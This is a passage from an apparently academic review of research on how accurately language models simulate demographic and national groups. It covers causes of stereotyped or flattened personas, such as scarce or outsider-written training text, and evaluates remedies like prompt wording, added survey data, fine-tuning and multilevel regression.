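One published example shows two ways to fail. The question asked who was the father of the nation and who declared independence in 1971. The human BNP supporter credited the declaration to Ziaur Rahman, an army officer who later founded the party. GPT-5's BNP persona called the war a collective effort and did not mention him, omitting the central point of the party's account. GPT-5's Awami League persona gave the same account as the human supporter, crediting Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, but the annotators marked it down. They accepted the human answer,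 which also accused the BNP of distorting history. A multiple-choice question would have detected the first failure but not the second, although a lack of partisan anger may not count as a failure.

Prama and colleagues report a significant accuracy gap for political and religious minorities, but their sample is too small to support this. The study's 2,080 answers amount to one human answer and one answer from each model for each persona and question. Each persona's score therefore depends on only 30 or 40 answers, and has a margin of error of 15 to 18 points when about half of them are good. GPT-5's male persona scored 73.3 percent and its female persona 60 percent, a difference of four answers out of 30. Buddhist personas generally did worst, but four of the six religious scores that the paper highlights as high belong to Hindu or Christian personas, not to the Muslim majority. The paper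 also attributes Jamba's lowest political score to the BNP persona in one place and to the Awami League persona in another.

The study has no comparison group from a country with more online text. If Americans wrote 100 demanding questions about their own history and party politics, models might do much worse than people on those questions too. The results are evidence of low persona fidelity in Bangladesh, but they cannot show that fidelity is lower there than in richer countries or that scarce text is the cause.

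High ratings would not prove fidelity either, because text can be easy to read and still portray people inaccurately. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), Lazik and colleagues had people compare ten generated profiles of imaginary software users with ten written by specialists who had little experience of writing such profiles. People found the generated profiles clearer and more informative, but also more positive and more stereotypical.

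### Why text and survey answers seem to disagree

These studies found too little variety within simulated groups. That is compatible with the finding of some survey studies that models exaggerate the differences between groups. In Rennard and Xypolopoulos's simulations of Pew surveys, for example, stating a political party shifted GPT-4o-mini's answers nearly twice as far as party affiliation shifts real people's answers.

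If ten Hispanic personas all described cooking with their grandmother, and ten Asian personas all described making kimchi with their parents, there would be almost no variety within either group, and anyone could tell the groups apart. Ten real people from each group might describe work, children, illness and hobbies, so their answers would vary a lot within each group but differ little between groups.

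Wang and colleagues found that the same models both wrote less varied answers and exaggerated the differences between identities, making them even larger than in outsiders' imitations. These findings are partly linked, because their test for exaggeration, like Chen and colleagues' stereotyping index, also gives a higher score when the answers within each group are more alike.

The novelty measure used by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues has a similar problem. They interpret it as the difference in themes between racial groups, and it was 0.314 to 0.453 for the models and 0.105 for people. But they calculate it by comparing the variety within a group with the variety of the whole collection, so a group can score high just because its texts are repetitive. Consistent with this, the five groups' novelty scores are in exactly the opposite order to their variety scores. The marked words are clearer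 evidence that the themes differed.

Closed questions can also understate differences between groups. In most combinations of newer models and World Values Survey questions that da Silva and colleagues tested, simulated groups differed too little. The task seems to matter for text as well, since Wang and colleagues found far smaller differences between personas on the labelling and rewriting tasks. Asking a persona to describe itself, or to explain what it is like to be Black, prompts a model to write about identity, whereas a question about trust in banks does not.

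A model's text and answer probabilities can also differ in how they represent the same group. A model might give "agree" a probability of 60 percent and "disagree" 40 percent, matching the survey, and then write 100 explanations that all appeal to heritage and resilience. Or it might write 100 very different explanations that all agree with the survey statement. The probabilities show how far opinion is divided, and the texts show how people would express and justify their opinions. Researchers can test both on the same sample by asking people and the model to write an answer and then choose the option that fits it best. Wang and colleagues' participants rated their own answers in a similar way.

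## How scarce and second-hand data can produce stereotypes

Researchers often attribute stereotyped personas to a model's training text, but that text can have two different problems. The model may have seen too little text about a group, so it answers as it would for people in general or for a better-documented group. Or it may have seen plenty of text about the group, but most of it written by outsiders. Adding more text of the same kind would help with the first problem but not the second.

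### Too little text

Suppose that 60 percent of people in general agree with a statement, but only 30 percent of one group do. A cautious way to estimate the group's figure is to start from the default of 0.60, give it the weight of 50 observations, and average it with *n* real observations of the group:

estimate = (50 × 0.60 + *n* × 0.30) / (50 + *n*).

With 5,000 observations, the estimate is 0.303. With only ten, it is 0.55, which is close to the default. This is only an analogy for training, because a language model has no explicit default for each group and doesn't store a count of observations.

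In this example, scarce data does harm only when a group differs from the default. If the group's true figure were 0.58, the estimate from ten observations would be 0.597, an error of less than two points. This would help explain why models simulate some very small groups well.

The estimate also always lies between the default and the truth, so the group looks too much like everyone else. This flattening is almost the opposite of caricature. Scarcity could still produce a stereotype if the default came from a similar but better-documented group, or if the few available texts all dealt with one subject, such as a war or a festival.

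### Plenty of text by outsiders

Now suppose that text is abundant, but outsiders' texts give the impression that only 10 percent of the group agree. Members' own texts reflect the true figure of 30 percent. If outsiders wrote 800 of every 1,000 texts and a model learned the average, its estimate would be

0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.14.

| Texts by outsiders | Texts by members | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
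| 800 | 200 | 0.14 |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 0.14 |
| 1,600 | 200 | 0.12 |
| 800 | 1,000 | 0.21 |

Ten times as much text in the same proportions would not change the error. Adding another 800 texts by outsiders would increase it, while adding 800 by members would reduce it. In this example, the model also exaggerates how much the group differs from people in general, putting the difference at 46 points instead of 30. Outsiders could just as easily underestimate the difference, so this kind of error can go in either direction.

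The two problems can partly offset each other. If the model starts from the default of 0.60 and averages in texts that suggest 0.14, its estimate is too high when there are few texts and too low when there are many. The errors cancel at about 94 texts, and every further text makes the estimate worse. A study that compared the amount of text about each group with how accurately the model simulates that group might therefore find no relationship, even if the training text caused all the errors.

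### The argument from how models learn

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue that both misportrayal and flattening follow from the way models learn to predict online text.

One possible explanation for misportrayal is that people rarely state their identity when they write. A Black woman who reviews a restaurant or asks for help with a spreadsheet has no reason to mention her race, so a model gets few chances to connect the words "Black woman" with what Black women write about everyday life. Those words appear mainly in texts about identity, many of which outsiders write. Even the texts by Black women are unrepresentative, because they come from women who chose to write about being a Black woman. This would help explain why generated self-descriptions dwell on heritage and resilience, while people's own self-descriptions mention work and hobbies.

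The argument can also apply to a majority, because it depends on who writes about a group rather than on the group's size. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why models misportray white people, but they did not measure who wrote the texts that mention each group.

The researchers tested one consequence of this argument. Online text more often comes with its author's name than with the author's race, so a name in the prompt should bring a model closer to what members of the group write. When the researchers replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, the models' answers for Black men and Black women often moved towards those of real group members, though not all the way. The result fits the argument, but removing the word "Black" from the prompt may also have made the models less likely to write about race.

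In standard training, a model does best by reproducing the real mix of answers, including the less common ones. Their argument about flattening, that training erases differences within a group by rewarding a model for producing the likelier text, is therefore too strong as it stands. The penalty for each word is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose 70 percent of texts continue with "agree" and 30 percent with "disagree". A model that predicts 70 and 30 percent has an average penalty of 0.61. One that predicts 99 percent "agree" has an average penalty of 1.39, because its penalty is very large for the 30 percent of texts that continue with "disagree".

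Training by likelihood can still disadvantage small groups in other ways. The total penalty counts every word equally, so errors in rare text add little to it. If a prompt says only "woman" and white women wrote most of the relevant text, the output will mostly reflect their answers. But neither effect explains why a hundred answers from one persona repeat the same theme. The repetition probably comes from a later step, such as training with human feedback or settings that exclude unlikely words when the model writes.

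Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked models to divide 1,000 people among the answer options and found more disagreement within the simulated groups than within the real ones. This was true whether the prompt stated one, two or three identities, and it remained true after the researchers removed refusals to answer. Some of the extra disagreement may come from models hedging when they state percentages. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models learn only a group's typical answer.

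### Rare facts and rare cultures

The clearest evidence that scarcity matters comes from older research on how models learn facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and his birthplace, Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model from 2022, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000.

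People with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare subjects aren't simply harder. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and changed little on those that had few. This is good evidence that the documents caused the difference in accuracy.

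A default guess is much less useful for facts than for opinions. Someone who has never read about Dante is unlikely to guess that he was born in Florence, but they may get close to Malay Singaporeans' views on trust by giving the national figure, even if they have read nothing about those views. Results about how well models learn facts are therefore weak evidence about how faithfully they simulate personas.

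The study also found that, for the rarest questions, accuracy could be predicted from the number of documents that mentioned Dante and Florence together, but not from the number that mentioned either one alone. By the same reasoning, counting the texts that mention Jewish Americans may be a poor way to estimate how well a model can predict their views on pensions. Researchers would need to count texts that connect the group with the subject.

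A later study, *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to testing group identities. It used OLMo-7B, a small open model whose training data is searchable. The researchers had the model complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", 300 times for each of 110 cultures, and did the same for clothing. They then searched the training data for documents linking each food or garment to the culture.

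An item counted as memorised for a culture if that culture accounted for an unusually large share of the documents mentioning the item, as Japan might for miso soup. Cultures that appeared in more documents tended to have more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Thirteen of the 110 cultures had no memorised foods, and 65 had no memorised clothes.

For cultures with little text, the model fell back on two kinds of default.

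- Most completions named generic items such as chicken or T-shirts. Items that the model produced for at least half of the cultures dominated 79 percent of the food responses and 91 percent of the clothing responses.
- Others borrowed from better-documented cultures, such as a kimono for a Korean neighbour. The more documents on food or clothing a culture had, the more often its items turned up in completions about other cultures, with correlations of 0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing.

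This closely resembles the scarcity analogy, including its implication that scarce data usually produces blandness. National dishes and costumes appeared mostly for cultures with a lot of text. Memorised items made up 42 percent of the food responses about Mexicans and none of those about Trinidadians. A neighbour who eats a national dish every night is arguably a stereotype too, and in this test that stereotype required plenty of text. The exception is borrowing from another culture, since scarcity could lead a model to stereotype a Korean by putting them in a kimono.

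Part of the correlation comes from the method. When several cultures eat the same food, a culture with few documents rarely accounts for a large share of the texts about it, so its foods are less likely to count as memorised regardless of what the model has learned. The evidence also comes from one small model and covers food and clothing rather than opinions.

No study seems to have counted the text by or about different groups and tested whether models simulate groups with more text more accurately. The closest evidence on opinions is that models more accurately simulate people in richer countries with more internet users, but wealth and internet use are very indirect measures of how much text a model was trained on.

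### Text by members compared with news about them

The best test of whether it matters who wrote the training text uses stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people. *Towards WinoQueer* (2022) predicted that training on text by queer people would reduce a model's bias more than training on news about them. *WinoQueer* (Felkner, Jang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 45,540 pairs of sentences, built from stereotypes that 295 LGBTQ+ people had reported as harmful to them. Each pair applied the same stereotype to an LGBTQ+ person in one sentence and to a straight or cisgender person in the other.

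The bias score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the sentence about the LGBTQ+ person, so the ideal is 50. The researchers trained 16 small models further on about 4.1 million sentences of US news about LGBTQ+ issues, and separately on about the same number of sentences from tweets. The amount of data therefore cannot explain a difference between the results.

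| | No further training | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bias score | 66.5 | 57.2 | 49.5 |
| Average distance from 50 | 16.5 | 9.2 | 7.5 |

Average scores fell by 9.3 points with news and 17.0 with tweets. Felkner and colleagues report reductions of 10.28 and 17.98 points, apparently because the changes they list for one model do not match its scores.

The average overstates how well the tweets worked. Half of the models trained on tweets scored below 50, meaning they linked the stereotypes more with straight and cisgender people, and these errors cancelled out the scores that were still above 50. Measured by distance from 50, tweets had an advantage over news of less than two points and did better in 10 of the 16 models. News worked better for stereotypes about non-binary people and people described as queer.

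Even this advantage may not come from who wrote the tweets. The researchers found them through hashtags, many from campaigns against anti-trans laws, and did not check the writers' identities. Campaigners argue directly against stereotypes, while news reports may repeat hostile claims when covering them. Tweets are also shorter and more informal than news. The news still reduced bias, so text about a group can help if it is less prejudiced than the text the model had already learned from.

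The experiment measures how readily models link stereotypes with a group, not how accurately they simulate its members. A model could have a perfect score of 50 and still wrongly predict what LGBTQ+ people think about taxes. The models tested had at most 1.5 billion parameters and are far weaker than current ones.

### Before and after instruction tuning

Besides the training text, a later stage of training may contribute to stereotypes. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, and they may discourage it from generalising about race. Comparing models before and after this stage can separate its effects from those of the original training.

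To examine the finding that combined personas lose race and religion more often than the survey data justify, Rennard and Xypolopoulos gave the same prompt to the base model, which had not yet had instruction tuning, and to the tuned version. The prompt looked like a database of survey records. Two completed records on neutral subjects, such as how people commute, showed the format, and the model had to fill in the next one.

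| Model | Identity | Shortfall in base model (points) | Change after tuning (points) | Smallest change the test could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Race | −10.8 | +0.6 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Religion | −5.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Race | −7.3 | −1.2 | 5.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Religion | −3.6 | +1.9 | 5.3 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the race shortfall was already −10.8 points before instruction tuning, and tuning barely changed it (the 95 percent confidence interval for the change was −3.5 to +4.7 points). Switching to the tuned model's conversation format made no further difference. Instruction tuning therefore cannot be the main source of this model's race shortfall, though it could have changed it by a few points.

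The Mistral-7B results agree, but they are weaker evidence than they seem because they cover only two survey waves and the test could not have reliably detected a change of 3.6 points, which is the entire religion shortfall. Neither comparison applies to commercial models, whose base versions outside researchers cannot access.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos infer that the shortfall reflects norms in the training text, but they did not test this. A shortfall that exists before tuning comes from the original training, but it could have several causes there, including how much text the model saw about a group, who wrote that text, what it was about and how the model learned to combine several facts in a prompt.

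Scarce data is an unlikely cause here. English text about Black Americans is plentiful, and a model that lacked it should give nearly the same answers for every racial group. But Llama's base model exaggerated the differences between groups. When the prompt stated one identity, the model's answers for different groups within a category, such as race or age, differed by 0.19 to 0.23 on average, compared with 0.07 to 0.15 among real people. Random variation in the model's output may explain some of that excess.

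The shortfall also measures how often race influences a combined persona, not how accurately the model simulates any racial group. A model that chose between identities at random would produce a shortfall for race even if nothing about race in its training text were unusual.

Scarce data could contribute in a narrower way, because published survey tables usually cover one identity at a time. A model that has memorised the figures for Black adults and for Republicans, but has seen none for Black Republicans, might repeat one of those two sets of figures for them. If so, collapse should be most common where the model's answers for the single identities are most accurate. But when Rennard and Xypolopoulos divided GPT-4o-mini's results into three equal groups by that accuracy, the rates of collapse were almost identical, at 78.5, 78.0 and 78.7 percent.

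### Information that a model has but does not use

A model can also simulate a group badly even when it has learned a lot about that group. In an August 2026 study, Robbani distinguishes three properties of the information inside a model. Suppose younger and older Democrats give similar answers to a survey, while younger Republicans answer differently from both.

- The information is readable if a simple statistical model can estimate each group's answers from the language model's activations.
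- It is faithfully represented if the activations for the two Democratic groups are closer to each other than to those for young Republicans.
- It is used if changing the activations for one group into those for another changes the answer accordingly.

If a model has seen little text about a group, its information about that group should be hard to read or poorly organized. If the information is well organized but has little effect on the model's answers, more text about the group may not help.

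Mistral-7B had both problems, depending on the combination of identities. For race with religion, its internal arrangement matched the survey poorly, as did those of Qwen3-8B, a newer model from Alibaba, and two versions of Qwen3-8B trained further on human behaviour. The match also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. At the location in Mistral-7B that matched the survey best, the correlation was 0.16 with one prompt and 0.45 with another. The survey distances were very reliable, so sampling noise does not explain the weak match.

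Some of the agreement could come from the wording alone, since the descriptions "Democrat aged 18–29" and "Democrat aged 30–49" are similar, and so are the two groups' views. Robbani used a separate small language model to measure how similar the descriptions were, then removed the effect of that similarity from the comparison. At the location that worked best across all combinations, the agreement remained significant for all except race with religion.

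To test whether the model used this information, Robbani copied the activations at the words stating the identity from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another. If the model relied on these activations, its answer should have moved towards the real answers of the first group. The effect was clearest for race with political ideology, where the internal arrangement matched the survey only weakly (about 0.3). Copying one layer for this pair moved answers 42 percent as far as rewriting the whole identity in the prompt did. For education with income, where the match was stronger (about 0.6), no layer had a reliable effect.

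The model could therefore have a good internal arrangement without using it. But each test covered only 12 pairs of groups in one model, and the effects were fractions of a small total, since even rewriting the whole identity hardly changed the answers. Robbani also took the answers from letter probabilities, and identity might have more influence on longer written responses.

The study does not rule out scarce data as a cause, because the model's internal information about groups was well arranged but less useful for estimating their answers. For groups defined by age and party, estimates from the model's activations had an average error of 0.211 (earth mover's distance), compared with 0.133 for an average of other groups' real answers. A model that had seen more text about each group's views might have learned more about how the groups differ on particular questions.

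### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Too little text | Answers drift towards a general default or a better-documented group, and more accurate text helps whoever wrote it | Li and colleagues found this drift for food and clothing, in one small model |
| Text mostly by outsiders | Answers resemble outsiders' imitations, and text by members helps more than the same amount by outsiders | Wang and colleagues found the resemblance for a few groups; Felkner and colleagues found a small advantage for tweets, but measured stereotypes |
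| Instruction tuning | The errors are small or absent in the base model | Rennard and Xypolopoulos found the race shortfall already present in two open base models |
| Information not used | Activations match the survey even where answers do not, and changing the prompt's identity barely changes the answer | Robbani found this for some combinations of identities in one model |

Nobody has yet tested how added text affects persona fidelity while holding either its amount or its authorship fixed. Further training in under-represented languages would not separate the two. For example, people in northern Nigeria probably write most Hausa text, so adding it would give a model both more text about them and more text by them. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of the same base model on equal amounts of text about a group, covering the same subjects, with one set written by members and the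 other by outsiders. Both copies would then answer survey questions that members had already answered. Equal improvement would mean that the amount of text was the main problem, while improvement only in the copy trained on members' text would mean that authorship was the problem.

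## Experiments that try to close the gaps

A change to the prompt or the model can raise average fidelity without helping the groups that the model simulates worst. It can also narrow the gap between groups by making the model less accurate for the group it simulates best. Every remedy therefore needs to be tested for both average fidelity and the gap. The table gives results for the main remedies researchers have tried and shows which ones need survey answers from the groups being simulated.

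| Remedy | Study | Did average fidelity rise? | Did the gap shrink? | Needs the group's survey answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview format, for survey answers | *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* | In four of five models | Mixed, with tiny changes | No |
| Interview format or names, for written text | *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* | Fewer distinctive words in all five models | Yes, on that measure | No |
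| Prompts in the local language | Jian and colleagues | Usually | Not in four of eight models | No |
| The group's real answers to other questions | Jian and colleagues | In eight of nine models | Almost always | Yes |
| Further training in a local language | Jian and colleagues | Slightly, in all six languages | Gains were uneven | No |
| General preference training | Jian and colleagues | Mostly not | Mostly not | No |
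| Training on the answers of groups | Tan and colleagues | In all seven models | Depends on the measure | Yes |
| Training on national answers | da Silva and colleagues | Closer national average, but no better overall score | No sign of it | Only national averages |

### The wording of the prompt

Telling GPT-4o-mini to combine both identities in a persona had no effect on identity collapse. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* tested less direct changes on five open models, using 15 groups that combined five racial or ethnic labels with three genders. Some prompts assigned the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some asked the model to think of such a person, and others presented an interview in which the persona answers questions about race and gender. The prompts also conveyed identity in different ways, through a plain description, a list of labelled categories, or a title and surname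 such as "Ms. Garcia". The interview format only restates demographic facts, unlike the two-hour interviews behind Park and colleagues' simulations.

Both the interview format and the use of names reduced stereotyping in self-descriptions and social media profiles. All five models used fewer marked words, which here are words that distinguish a group's personas from white or male ones. The number of marked words also varied less between groups. The interview format lowered the standard deviation between groups from roughly 25 words to 15 in Gemma-3-27B, which had the largest differences, and from roughly 7 to 4 in OLMo-2-7B.

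The prompt format could also change the language of the reply. Although the prompts were in English, OLMo-2-32B wrote 72 percent of its self-descriptions for Hispanic personas in another language when a plain description assigned the role directly. In the interview format, it wrote all of them in English. Llama-3.1-8B's non-English share was slightly higher in the interview format, at 13 percent compared with 8 percent.

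Some of these improvements may be misleading. A name can reduce stereotypes because the model does not associate it with the intended group. Most of the ten surnames for Black personas were Haitian or West African, and models sometimes treated them as French, describing "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris. The interview format also made some models drop the persona and answer as an AI assistant. Gemma-3-27B did this in up to 100 percent of replies for some combinations of prompt and group, particularly for non-binary personas. The researchers removed these replies, which left less text to analyse, and less text produces fewer statistically distinctive words even if the stereotypes are unchanged.

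The researchers tested survey answers with 100 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel and the eight groups for which Pew had data. The interview format brought simulated response distributions closer to the real ones in four of the five models. In OLMo-2-7B, it reduced the average earth mover's distance from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt described the persona in plain words, but the distance stayed at 0.14 when the prompt gave only a name. Random answers scored 0.25.

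The interview format hardly changed the gap between groups. The standard deviation between groups started at about 0.016, then rose in Llama-3.3-70B and fell in Llama-3.1-8B, in both cases by 0.002 or less.

All five models generally matched Black respondents' answer distributions best and white respondents' worst, so this gap did not put minorities at a disadvantage. When the researchers instead checked whether a model's most likely answer was the group's most common one, most models did best for Asians and white women.

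OLMo-2-7B, one of the two smallest models, matched the survey best, while Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B usually did no better than random answers. This does not prove that small models know more about these groups. Llama-3.3-70B was good at identifying the most common answer, but its distributions were far too narrow, and it gave a single option a probability above 99.9 percent in 88 percent of cases. The researchers took the answers from the probabilities the models assigned to each answer letter, and the larger models might have done much better if asked to state percentages.

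### Prompts in local languages

Jian and colleagues prompted models in Chinese, Arabic and Spanish using the World Values Survey's own translations of the questions. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B put all its probability on Jordanians choosing freedom over security when prompted in English, but put 79 percent on security when prompted in Arabic, much closer to the real figure of 90 percent.

Translating the prompts raised accuracy for most combinations of model and language, but both Llama-3 models became less accurate in Arabic-speaking countries, as did Qwen2.5-3B in Spanish-speaking ones. Accuracy also became less even across countries in four models. Their gains went mainly to particular language groups, which replaced English-speaking countries as the best simulated. Translation could therefore replace one bias with another in studies that compare countries.

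### Real answers to other questions

Adding survey data to the prompt worked better. For each target question, Jian and colleagues gave the model the real distribution of the same group's answers to three other questions. For example, before asking a persona of a young Ethiopian about the importance of family, they told the model that the persona was 62.5 percent likely to call friends very important.

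The researchers compared four ways of choosing the three questions. The table shows results for the simplest, which picks questions that share words with the target question. The index is the same as in the 59-country audit, where a lower number means more even accuracy.

| Model | Average accuracy, before → after | Worst country, before → after | Index, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 0.739 → 0.768 | 0.66 → 0.71 | 0.049 → 0.026 |
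| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.675 → 0.746 | 0.62 → 0.71 | 0.029 → 0.022 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.642 → 0.607 | 0.58 → 0.58 | 0.043 → 0.025 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.628 → 0.711 | 0.55 → 0.66 | 0.045 → 0.027 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.627 → 0.710 | 0.56 → 0.67 | 0.036 → 0.022 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.623 → 0.642 | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.045 → 0.039 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 → 0.637 | 0.55 → 0.59 | 0.055 → 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.539 → 0.608 | 0.50 → 0.56 | 0.045 → 0.040 |
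| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.538 → 0.594 | 0.48 → 0.53 | 0.053 → 0.034 |

GLM-4-9B's scores became more even across countries because its worst country score rose by about 0.05 while its best stayed at about 0.80. Llama-2-7B's scores also became more even, but only because its best fell from about 0.69 to 0.65 while its worst did not change. The index improves in both cases, so it needs to be read alongside the score for the worst country.

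Across all four selection methods, average accuracy rose in 32 of 36 combinations of model and method, and the index improved in 35. The index worsened only when the researchers searched for related questions using Qwen2.5-7B's own elaboration of the target question. In that case it went from 0.045 to 0.072, although average accuracy rose to 0.573. Jian and colleagues suggest that the elaboration contained the model's existing assumptions, so the search returned questions that confirmed them.

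Making accuracy more even across countries did not always weaken its link with national wealth and development. For GLM-4-9B, several selection methods improved accuracy most in poorer countries. ChatGLM3-6B's scores became more even, but the remaining differences between countries followed the economic, political and cultural indicators more closely than before.

The experiment may exaggerate how much the added answers help, because the same respondents supplied both the answers in the prompt and the benchmark, and some cells had as few as 11 people. If a cell happened to contain unusually traditional people, their answers about religion would help the model match their equally unusual answers about family. The model's score would then improve because it reproduced a quirk of the sample.

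The experiment also had no control in which the prompt contained the national answers or another group's answers, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from information about the particular group and how much from showing the model what realistic response distributions look like.

### Further training on languages and preferences

Jian and colleagues tested whether training on more text in a language would help. They took existing versions of Llama-2-7B, each trained further on a mixture of English and one other language (Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish). They gave these versions and the original the same instruction tuning, then used them to simulate people in 12 countries where the six languages are spoken.

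Average accuracy rose for every language, but not in every country. The Arabic version was about 1.6 percent more accurate on average than the original, but the change ranged from a 1.2 percent loss in Jordan to a 3.4 percent gain in Morocco. Arabic text comes from many countries, so more of it does not necessarily include more about Jordanians. None of the 12 countries was English-speaking, so the experiment cannot show whether the gap with English-speaking countries narrowed.

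Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of replies with the better one marked, generally did not help. Jian and colleagues used general preference data labelled by either people or a GPT model. Three of the models they trained, Mistral-7B and the two smaller Qwen models, had also been in the original 59-country audit. All 12 trained versions of those three were less accurate than the originals, and the accuracy of ten varied more across countries.

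Labels from people preserved accuracy better than labels from GPT. In nine of ten comparisons across the five models, the version trained on human labels was at least as accurate. The training method sometimes mattered far more. A Llama-2-7B model that learned directly from human-labeled pairs scored 0.828. Another version trained on the same labels scored 0.597 using reinforcement learning, which scores new replies that the model writes during training.

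### Training on Singaporean survey answers

Tan and colleagues trained models on the most common answer to each of 214 questions within each of 50 Singaporean groups, such as Malays, Buddhists and women aged 25 to 34. They then tested seven open models on the 48 combinations of groups they had left out of the training data, such as Malay Muslims.

Average accuracy rose from 45.0 to 62.4 percent. The gains ranged from 2.9 percentage points for Phi-4-mini to 36.4 for Sailor2-8B, which went from the least accurate of the seven models to the most accurate, at 72.0 percent. Five of the seven overtook GPT-4.1, which scored 57.4 percent without this training.

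The test combinations were new to the models, but each of the 214 questions had appeared in the training data 50 times, once for each group. A model could therefore improve a lot just by learning how Singaporeans usually answer each question, especially since all the groups shared the same most common answer on 49 of them. Some of the combinations also differed little from groups in the training data. "Malay" was one of those groups, and nearly all the survey's Malays were Muslim, so the training data already contained nearly all the right answers for Malay Muslims.

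A useful baseline would have been to give every test group the most common answer from the training data. Without it, we cannot tell how much of the 17.4 points came from learning about Singapore in general and how much from learning about its minorities. The experiment also does not test whether the training would help with questions outside the survey, where a simulation would be most useful.

The improvement carried over only weakly to written replies. A separate language model compared the trained models' replies with GPT-4.1's and judged which better expressed the group's values. Training raised the open models' win rate by an average of 2.2 percentage points, and several of the individual changes were not statistically significant.

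### How one gap narrowed while another widened

Tan and colleagues report that training narrowed the gap in accuracy between groups but widened the gap in the size of errors. They measured each gap as

(highest value − lowest value) / highest value.

The average gap in accuracy fell from 0.240 to 0.179, but the average gap in mean error size rose from 0.280 to 0.336. One possible reason is that accuracy gives no credit for near misses, so a model might get more answers exactly right for a disadvantaged group while its remaining mistakes for that group stay large.

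Another explanation is that the formula divides by the highest value. Training raises accuracy and reduces errors, so the divisor grows when the formula uses accuracy and shrinks when it uses errors. The groups defined by age and ethnicity show this effect in averages over the seven models.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 0.489 | 0.677 |
| Lowest accuracy | 0.381 | 0.552 |
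| Difference | 0.108 | 0.125 |
| Difference / highest accuracy | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Largest error | 0.313 | 0.215 |
| Smallest error | 0.232 | 0.145 |
| Difference | 0.081 | 0.070 |
| Difference / largest error | 0.26 | 0.33 |

The plain differences between the best and worst groups moved in the opposite direction from the published gaps. The difference in accuracy grew, while the difference in error size shrank. Among the groups defined by ethnicity and religion, both differences shrank.

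Training therefore widened the gap in errors only in relative terms. The absolute difference shows how much extra error to expect for older Malays. The relative gap is more useful for judging whether every group improved by the same proportion, which they did not. Malays aged 55 to 64 gained the least accuracy of the 13 groups defined by age and ethnicity, at 15.5 points, and had the lowest accuracy after training.

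Sampling noise in the benchmark may also have helped widen the relative gap. Training cannot remove this noise, so it makes up a larger share of the remaining error as the model's other errors shrink, and it is greater for small groups.

### Training on national answers

Da Silva and colleagues tested a different kind of training, which teaches the model a whole country's typical answers. They followed the CultureLLM method, which rewrites World Values Survey questions in several ways and pairs them with the country's aggregate answer. They made a German and a Mexican version of each of six open models and tested them on four questions that were not in the training data.

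The Mexican versions came 0.038 closer to Mexico's average response distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. But their overall fidelity score for Mexico, which also depends on how well the model reproduces differences between groups, fell by 0.010. Across all five countries tested, the overall score fell by an average of 0.014 after Mexican training and 0.024 after German training.

These results make sense because training on a national figure can move a model's answers for every group towards that figure, but the figure contains no information about how the groups differ.

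Tan and colleagues' training data did contain those differences, which may be why their models improved for particular groups. But they also tested their models on questions from the training data, while da Silva and colleagues used new questions, so we can't tell from the two experiments whether the training data or the choice of test questions mattered more.

### Estimating small groups without a language model

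The two remedies with the largest gains are adding a group's answers to the prompt and training the model on them. Both need the human data that the simulation is supposed to replace. Researchers who have such data can also analyze them without a language model. The standard way to do so for small groups is multilevel regression and post-stratification, a four-step method that political scientists often use to estimate opinion in US states from national polls.

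1. Researchers survey the whole population and record each respondent's traits, such as race, party, age and region.
2. They fit a regression that predicts the answer from those traits. It is multilevel because it treats the effects of, say, different regions as related, and pulls the estimates for regions with few respondents towards what is typical.
3. They use the regression to predict the answer in every cell, including cells with no respondents at all.
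4. They average the predictions, weighting each cell by its number of people in the real population. This is the post-stratification.

The second step is what makes small groups manageable. In an earlier example, adding the separate effects of race and party predicted that 45 percent of Black Republicans would agree with a statement. Now suppose that 60 percent of the Black Republicans in a survey agree. A simplified version of the regression's compromise is

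estimate = *w* × 0.60 + (1 − *w*) × 0.45, where *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²).

Here *τ* is how far cells typically differ from the prediction, and *s* is the standard error of the observed figure. If *τ* is 0.05 and the survey has 30 Black Republicans, *w* is 0.24 and the estimate is 49 percent. With 300, *w* is 0.76 and the estimate is 56 percent. As the number of respondents grows, the estimate depends more on the group's own answers and less on related groups.

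The last step corrects for a sample with the wrong mix of people. Suppose the regression estimates that 60 percent of Black Republicans under 50 agree, and 40 percent of older ones. If 70 percent of the survey's Black Republicans are over 50, the uncorrected figure is 46 percent. If only 30 percent are over 50 in the real population, the corrected figure is 54 percent:

0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.54.

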